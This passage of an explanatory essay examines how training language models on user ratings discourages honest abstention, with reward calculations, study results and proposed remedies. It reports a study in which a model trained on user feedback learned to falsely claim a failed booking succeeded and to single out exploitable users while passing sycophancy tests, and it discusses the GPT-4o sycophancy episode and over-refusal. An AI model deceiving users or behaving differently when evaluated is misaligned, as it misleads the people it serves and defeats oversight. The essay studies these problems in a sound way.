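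The people whose choices trained the reward model had a much weaker preference against doubt than the model did. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 4.5% of the texts they chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, they chose texts with these phrases 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a bias against uncertainty, but the texts differed in other ways, and some of those expressing doubt may have been worse overall. The reward model also deducted more than three points for confident phrases, so part of its penalty for doubt may be for adding any phrase about certainty to a short answer.

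Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by comparing identical replies. They added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy of a reply and a score between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher score, even when people had originally rejected the reply. When the worse of two different replies had the high score and the better one had the low score, the reward models picked the worse reply much more often than they did without scores.

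Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a prominent ranking and the model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" to some answers and left others blunt. All five models scored blunt wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, even though a hedge at least warns the reader. The models' accuracy in picking a right answer over a wrong one also dropped by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

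Developers can change a reward model's biases if they try. The oldest of the five reward models favored long answers. The developers of several newer ones selected training data to remove that bias, and those models penalized long answers instead. The bias against answers that express doubt has persisted through the same period.

These three studies give good evidence that reward models score expressions of doubt too low. But they tested hedges and confidence scores, and none compared a wrong answer with a plain "I don't know", the comparison that matters most for abstention. An "I don't know" would probably score even lower than a hedged guess, since Arena visitors chose technical refusals less often than technical disclaimers.

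### The batch of 100 questions, scored by ratings

A calculation shows what would happen if a reward model learned people's ratings perfectly and nothing else affected training. Rounded to one decimal place, Nahar and colleagues' ratings were 3.8 for a right answer, 3.0 for a wrong one and 1.9 for a non-answer with an explanation. In the batch of 100 questions, a model that answers everything gets 74.5 right and 25.5 wrong, for an average rating of

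$$\frac{74.5 \times 3.8 + 25.5 \times 3.0}{100} \approx 3.60.$$

The more the model abstains, the lower its average falls:

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Non-answers | Average rating | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 74.5 | 25.5 | 0 | **3.60** | −2 |
| The 80 with at least 70% confidence | 68.5 | 11.5 | 20 | 3.33 | 34 |
| The 50 with 95% confidence | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 | 2.83 | **40** |

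Users rated the three policies in the reverse order of their scores at an error penalty of λ = 3. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the policy that does worst when errors are heavily penalized.

Let $R$, $W$ and $A$ be the average ratings for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns a higher rating than an abstention, on average, when

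$$p > \frac{A-W}{R-W} = \frac{1.9-3.0}{3.8-3.0} \approx -1.4.$$

A probability can't be negative, so answering always has a higher expected rating than abstaining. Even if the model were certain that its answer was wrong, it would get 3.0 for answering and 1.9 for abstaining. These ratings set the error penalty λ at about −0.6, which makes it a bonus for errors. Better calibration wouldn't lead the model to abstain, because abstaining has the lower expected rating at every level of confidence.

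The figure of 1.9 favors abstention because it comes from people who got only two explained non-answers among 18 replies. People who got four rated them about 1.4 on average, which would lower the most cautious policy's average to 2.58. For the model to abstain at all, people would have to rate non-answers above 3.0. A threshold of 75% would require a rating of 3.6, almost as high as for a right answer.

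Much of the problem comes from errors that raters don't notice. Suppose they recognized every wrong answer and rated it 1, while their other ratings stayed the same. The threshold would then be 0.9/2.8, or about 32%, and the model would get the best ratings by abstaining on the 20 hardest questions, where it is only 30% confident, even though raters disliked non-answers as much as before.

### What training on ratings has done to models

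GPT-4 became less well calibrated during reinforcement learning, according to a 2023 report, but this finding is now mainly of historical interest. It concerned the probabilities the model gave to its answers, so it doesn't show whether the model became less willing to decline to answer.

Zhou and colleagues compared how models word their answers at different stages of training. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the version that was only pretrained and the one with supervised fine-tuning used more doubtful phrases than confident ones, while the version trained with human feedback used more confident ones. The researchers found a similar reversal between Llama 2's pretrained and chat models. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of ratings, because released versions of a model can differ in several ways.

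In a more controlled test, Leng and colleagues took fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained them further with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. Accuracy generally improved, but the models' stated confidence became less well calibrated. When the researchers repeated the training with the same prompts and a reward model they had corrected for its bias, calibration was better. This is strong evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overstate its confidence. But the models answered every question, so this test didn't measure abstention either.

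In one experiment, a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learned to hide its failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when the model told them about the error. After training, the model would claim that the booking had succeeded, try to talk the user out of the trip, or act as though it had never attempted the booking.

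"I couldn't book your ticket" is different from "I don't know", but users learn at once from either reply that they haven't got what they asked for. If the model falsely confirms the booking, users are pleased until they reach the airport and find they have no ticket, and by then they have already rated the response.

Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect. In a different task, they made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users and behaved normally with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them to please them).

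If abstention worked the same way, a model might learn to guess more with the users who rate non-answers most harshly, and a test that gave no clues about the user could miss this. That is speculation, and the experiment used simulated users. The researchers defend the simulation by arguing that a small minority of real users probably give similar feedback.

A related problem appeared with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal,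 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. A small group of users seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged their reaction partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it had used in training. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A company that tested an update this way would probably also see a drop in abstention as an improvement.

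The rollback is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to bad behavior in a widely used product, but weak evidence about abstention, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its account. The company also changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. A flattering reply and a confident guess can both please someone who can't check them, so it is plausible that the same ratings would encourage both.

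Pasch measured how people react to non-answers, as did Nahar and colleagues, but neither study involved training a model on those reactions. Other researchers studied the effects of training on user ratings, but they measured confidence, wording, deception or sycophancy, not how often a model abstained before and after the training.

### Abstention can survive ratings and disappear without them

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3's abstention generally improved during preference training, contrary to the prediction. Most of the test's questions had flaws that a reader could spot, such as a false premise, and a rater may well prefer a reply that points out the flaw. A question about an obscure date has no such flaw for the rater to notice. The result therefore shows that preference training doesn't always reduce abstention, but not that abstention survives this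 training when the model merely lacks a fact.

Whether people favor abstention also depends on what they are asked to judge. Nahar and colleagues' participants gave individual non-answers low ratings, but at the end of the session they agreed (4.12 out of 5 on average) that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk giving false information. They also tended to agree (3.72) that they felt reassured when an AI acknowledged its limits instead of guessing. People easily endorse a principle when it requires no sacrifice, so these figures don't prove that they would rate individual replies differently. But the figures do suggest that most people would accept instructions to reward honest non-answers.

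Paid raters can be given scoring guidelines, unlike users who click a thumbs-down button. If the guidelines gave 5 points to a right answer, 4 to "I don't know" and 1 to a wrong answer, a model would earn more on average by answering only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Raters would still have to check the answers, or a convincing wrong guess would earn 5. Guidelines can also discourage abstention, as WildBench's grading instructions do. Zhou and colleagues propose training raters to notice their bias against uncertainty, but they didn't test this.

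Results from OpenAI's models suggest that other parts of training can outweigh any pressure user ratings create against abstaining. Later in 2025, after the rollback, the company reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. OpenAI hasn't said how much weight user ratings had in training either model.

Models can also stop abstaining when their training involves no users. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute models' failure to admit uncertainty to both human feedback and ordinary right/wrong rewards, and the evidence against right/wrong rewards is more direct. In Wei and colleagues' *TruthRL* experiments, training with a right/wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, and Tülu 3 got worse at abstaining once its training moved from preferences to automatically checked answers.

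Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show how much depends on the size of the rewards. In one of their experiments, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school math problems. A program checked each answer and paid a reward $r$ if it was right, while "I don't know" always earned a smaller reward $b$. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy before this training, counting only the questions it answers. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that the model will keep answering if

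$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

The average reward for an attempt has to be higher than the reward for abstaining. Under the three-valued reward, this condition becomes $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. (Adding λ to all three rewards doesn't affect the training and gives $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1+\lambda$.) The model started out about 70% accurate, so the two rewards would be equal at a penalty of about 2.3.

The prediction held up well. No model trained with $pr/b$ above 1 ended up answering only a fifth of the problems or fewer, but models trained with a low enough ratio did. Close to the tipping point the outcome was less certain, because a model that improves quickly enough during training can make answering worthwhile again. (In the paper, "honesty" in this experiment means the share of problems the model answers, so a collapse of honesty there is a collapse into abstention.)

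In these experiments, whether the model kept answering depended largely on its initial average accuracy rather than its chance of getting each question right. A modest change in the reward could therefore shift a model from answering most questions to answering very few, even if what users wanted had not changed.

Developers often train a model on both user ratings and automatically checked answers. If it abstains less after an update, they can't tell from that alone which one is responsible. They could find out by training two copies that differ only in whether user ratings contribute to the reward, and counting how often each abstains on the same questions. Ratings might remove needless abstentions as well as justified ones, so they would then have to make both copies answer the questions they declined to check which abstentions were justified.

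## Keeping abstention when ratings are used in training

Developers can learn things from user ratings that they can't learn from an answer key, such as whether a reply was clear or far too long. To keep using ratings without training the model to stop abstaining, a developer can change when people rate, what the reward model learns from the ratings, what people are asked on the rating form, or which questions the ratings apply to.

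Some developers may not need a remedy. In the preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), refusal had little bearing on which replies people chose, unlike in the Chatbot Arena votes that Pasch analyzed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a toolkit for measuring which traits raters favor. These vary between datasets. For instance, Arena voters didn't seem to favor polite replies the way other raters did. A developer could use the same approach to measure how often its own raters reject non-answers.

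### Rating after the outcome is known

In the ticket-booking experiment described earlier, simulated users rated the chatbot before they found out that they had no ticket. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, collected ratings after the outcome instead. Real outcomes can take a long time and harm people, so the researchers simulated them:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see.
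2. The customer buys one product or none.
3. Another language model supplies the outcome, such as whether the TV has the 8K resolution the customer needs.
4. The customer compares two such experiences and picks the better one, which becomes training data.

The outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

When chatbots were trained on ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose during training but customers made worse purchases. One of these chatbots claimed that two TVs had 8K resolution when none of the TVs did. The version trained on ratings given in hindsight acknowledged this.

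The researchers then tested both versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who each shopped for an item that had to meet a given requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot before and after buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. In the table, a decision is worth −1 if the item failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Value of decision | Regret rate |
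|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating couldn't have told the two chatbots apart. This is good evidence that early ratings can hide serious failures, but less direct evidence about abstention, because the chatbot could usually see the facts and only had to report them honestly. The training setup included some features marked "not specified", where an honest reply would be a kind of abstention, but the averages don't separate those cases.

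Hindsight also lowers the rating of a wrong answer without raising the rating of a non-answer. People who bought nothing learned nothing new, and someone who gets an "I don't know" never sees the error they avoided. To give abstention full credit, a developer would have to show raters the answer the model withheld. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that unfold in several stages, as the tenant's appeal would.

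### Correcting the reward model

Leng and colleagues kept the original ratings and corrected the reward model's preference for confident replies. Their two methods are based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a model on a reward model's scores.

PPO-M retrains the reward model. The researchers take a pair of replies, one chosen by raters and one rejected, and make two copies of each, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on the chosen reply and low confidence on the rejected one by minimizing

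$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr).$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected replies, and $h$ and $l$ are the high and low confidence scores. The function σ turns a difference in rewards into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence $s$ from a reply, gets a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares that with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores:

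$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

Suppose the running average is 1. A reply that scores 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 20%. A reply that scores 0 ends up with −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. Higher confidence therefore raises the final score only when the reply is better than average.

The table compares both methods with ordinary PPO on the same training prompts, using Llama 3 8B. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

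| Test and method | Calibration error | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, ordinary PPO | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA, ordinary PPO | 0.55 | 0.52 | 44.1% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-M | 0.40 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-C | 0.35 | 0.49 | 44.6% |

Both methods reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Llama 3 scored 14.1 with PPO-M and 13.7 with PPO-C, compared with 14.6 after standard PPO training. But the models' confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones at a rate close to guessing, so the models seem mostly to have become less confident overall. A threshold on that confidence would withhold many right answers along with the wrong ones.

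Neither method needs the correct answers, which keeps costs down but makes both depend on the raters' judgment. If raters chose a convincing false answer, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer that answer when it is stated with high confidence.

Fein and colleagues instead edited reward models that had already been trained. They averaged a model's internal activations on hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers stated bluntly, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. All five models then penalized hedges less. The models still scored blunt answers higher when they could pick out the right one, but scored hedged answers higher when they couldn't. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

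A similar edit to the models' preference for stated confidence had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model preferred and its own correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, so the strength has to be tuned for each model. Fein and colleagues didn't study how much language models pick up these biases during training. Neither they nor Leng and colleagues corrected the penalty for a plain "I don't know".

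### Asking about correctness separately

Users can rate how accurate an answer seems as well as how satisfying it is. Nahar and colleagues collected both ratings from their participants, and they caution against treating satisfaction as a measure of accuracy. They imagine a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. The user might suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to "I'm not confident enough to answer."

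Nobody can rate the accuracy of a non-answer, so a developer who trains on accuracy ratings has to decide what a non-answer is worth. Participants rated true answers at about 3.9 for accuracy and false ones at about 3.1. If each non-answer counted as 3.7, answering would pay only when the chance of being right was above

$$\frac{3.7-3.1}{3.9-3.1}=75\%.$$

The same people whose satisfaction ratings never favor abstention could therefore provide ratings that match an error penalty of λ = 3.

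The threshold is only as reliable as raters' ability to spot errors. If the model learned to write more convincing errors, and raters gave them 3.5, the threshold would drop to 50%. Training would then reward the persuasive writing that had weakened the safeguard. A second question also takes users more time, so fewer may answer it.

### Ratings for tone, checked answers for facts

A more reliable remedy is to use ratings only for requests such as letters and summaries, and to score responses to factual questions against known answers, with a penalty for errors. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining on questions with known answers can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation experiments support the same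 conclusion.

The main cost is collecting correct answers. An AI judge without an answer key is cheaper, but its leniency matters. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen model trained on factual questions from PopQA had these results:

| Method | Abstained | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key, high reward for abstaining | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| AI judge, same high reward | 17% | 33% | 50% |
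| AI judge with a stricter standard | 63% | 4% | 33% |

The ordinary judge kept rewarding wrong answers, and raising the reward for "I don't know" couldn't make up for that. At λ = 3, the model trained with the ordinary judge would score −49 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for the model trained with the answer key and 21 for the one trained with the stricter judge. A strict AI judge may therefore be good enough when errors do serious harm, although training with it led to many fewer right answers, and each result comes from only one or two training runs.

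Ratings of letters could still affect how a model answers factual questions, because the same model does both tasks. To limit this, a developer could use ratings only to compare answers with other answers and non-answers with other non-answers. Users could then help improve the wording of "I don't know" without choosing a guess over it. None of the experiments described here tested this method.

Models sometimes refuse too much and need the opposite correction. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model called SEAR to stop refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. On harmful prompts, the model received one reward for exploring harmful possibilities in its private reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it received a reward for being helpful. The rewards had to apply to separate parts of the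 reply, because applying their sum to the whole reply made the reasoning steadily more harmful and the model less helpful on harmless prompts.

This work concerns safety refusals, so its reward wouldn't teach a model which facts it lacks. But safety refusals and abstentions partly overlap inside models, so developers who use such a method should check that the model hasn't also become more likely to guess.

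### How much weight ratings can carry

Some developers will use ratings and checked answers on the same questions. If $w$ is the weight on ratings, the combined reward is

$$w \times \text{rating} + (1-w) \times \text{score}.$$

The ratings used earlier were 3.8 for a right answer, 3.0 for a wrong one and 1.9 for a non-answer. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, as 0.70, 0.50 and 0.225. At λ = 3, the matching scores are 1, −3 and 0. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average advantage of answering over abstaining is

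$$w(0.275+0.2p)+(1-w)(4p-3).$$

At 30% confidence, this is $0.335w-1.8(1-w)$, which stays negative until $w$ reaches about 0.84. At 70% confidence, it is $0.415w-0.2(1-w)$, which turns positive once $w$ passes about 0.33. A weight that leaves abstention intact on hopeless questions can therefore remove it on questions just below the threshold. In the batch of 100 questions, the best policy changes as follows:

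| Weight on ratings | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 80 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 100 | 25.5 |

Above about 0.92, the model would do best to answer even when it was certain to be wrong.

These weights depend on the scales. If the developer also rescaled the scores to the range from 0 to 1, abstention would fail at a weight of only 0.11 when confidence is 70%, and at 0.57 when confidence is 30%. A small weight on ratings isn't necessarily safe, so a developer should calculate the threshold that a mixture implies.

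Better-informed raters would help preserve abstention. If they recognized every wrong answer and rated it 1, the model would do best to abstain at 30% confidence whatever the weight. At 70% confidence, it would do best to abstain only while the weight was below about 0.43.

### A release test and a monitoring routine

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why a developer also needs a test that can stop a release. At the time, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block launches. It has since committed to treat hallucination and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. Such a test can detect lost abstention but can't restore it, and it can delay a good update. A model that has learned more facts should abstain less, so a simple minimum abstention rate would penalize improvement.

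An overall rate can also hide the damage. Suppose a model declines 500 of 1,000 test questions, 60 of them just below its threshold. If an update makes it answer 45 of those 60, overall abstention falls only from 50% to 45.5%, but abstention just below the threshold falls from 100% to 25%. A better routine would be:

1. *Fix the questions.* Keep a private set of factual questions with known answers, plus some unanswerable ones, out of all training. Use the same prompts, settings and grader every time.
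2. *Sort them once.* Before training on ratings begins, make the model answer each question many times and group the answerable questions by how often it is right, with narrow bands around the threshold. Keep the bands for later versions.
3. *Measure each band before and after training on ratings.* Record how often the model abstains, how often it is wrong, and how accurate it is when it isn't allowed to abstain.
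4. *Train a comparison copy* with everything except the ratings.

Sorting questions by success rate takes many samples. With 20 answers per question, about 42% of questions with a true success rate of 70% would appear to have a rate of 75% or higher. With 100 answers per question, about 16% would.

Using the same questions each time makes real changes easier to detect. Suppose that, in a band of 400 questions, the model starts answering 60 it used to decline and declining 20 it used to answer. The net change of 40 is more than four times its standard error (√80, or about 9), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

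The developer then has to work out the cause:

| Change after the update | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Abstention falls, but accuracy without abstention rises enough to justify it | The model has learned more |
| Abstention falls first just below the threshold, accuracy doesn't rise, and the copy trained without ratings doesn't change | Ratings |
| Abstention falls equally in both copies | Another part of training |

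AbstentionBench and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) both report that reasoning training can also reduce abstention, so the comparison copy provides the strongest evidence of whether ratings caused a fall. If abstention fell more on questions about obscure facts than on questions with false premises, that would also suggest that ratings were the cause, because raters can spot a false premise more easily than a wrong answer about an obscure fact.

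The routine should cover confident errors as well as abstentions, because one may improve while the other gets worse. Moon cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which confident errors increased across the training stages of Tülu 3, the model whose abstention generally improved during preference training.

Real training may not remove abstention in the order that the calculation predicts. Bottman and Oblomkov found that a model's chance of abstaining on a problem depended on more than how often it could solve that problem. When the penalty was four times the predicted tipping point, their model abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. Below the tipping point, it answered most of the problems on which abstaining would have scored better. The bands furthest from the threshold could therefore also change suddenly, so the developer should monitor every band.

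A reasonable release rule would block an update if abstention fell significantly in any band below the threshold, unless the model's accuracy in that band had risen enough to justify answering. The developer should also set a limit on needless abstentions, because otherwise a model could pass by declining every question.

### The charge of paternalism

All these remedies except hindsight ratings can override what users reward. One might object that a company has no right to decide that people are wrong to prefer a guess to "I don't know". Adults often take advice from unreliable friends, and someone choosing a quiz answer or a name for a cat may reasonably want a guess.

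Satisfaction can differ from *informed preference*, which is what people would choose if they knew how the answer turned out. In Liang and colleagues' study, people thought much less of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings once they learned the outcome. Training on ratings given after people learn the outcome respects their judgment at least as much as training on immediate ones. Nahar and colleagues likewise argue that dissatisfaction alone doesn't justify relaxing a model's abstention policy, especially in medicine and law.

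But this reply doesn't justify every high threshold. Liang and colleagues' chatbot misled people about products, whereas someone who knows that an answer is only a guess may still want it. Offering a labeled guess on request, as suggested earlier, would meet that need.

Training on average ratings also sets how confident the model must be before it answers users, without consulting them. A tenant facing eviction would get the threshold that suited everyone who clicked a thumbs-up, including people who had asked low-stakes questions and never checked the answers.
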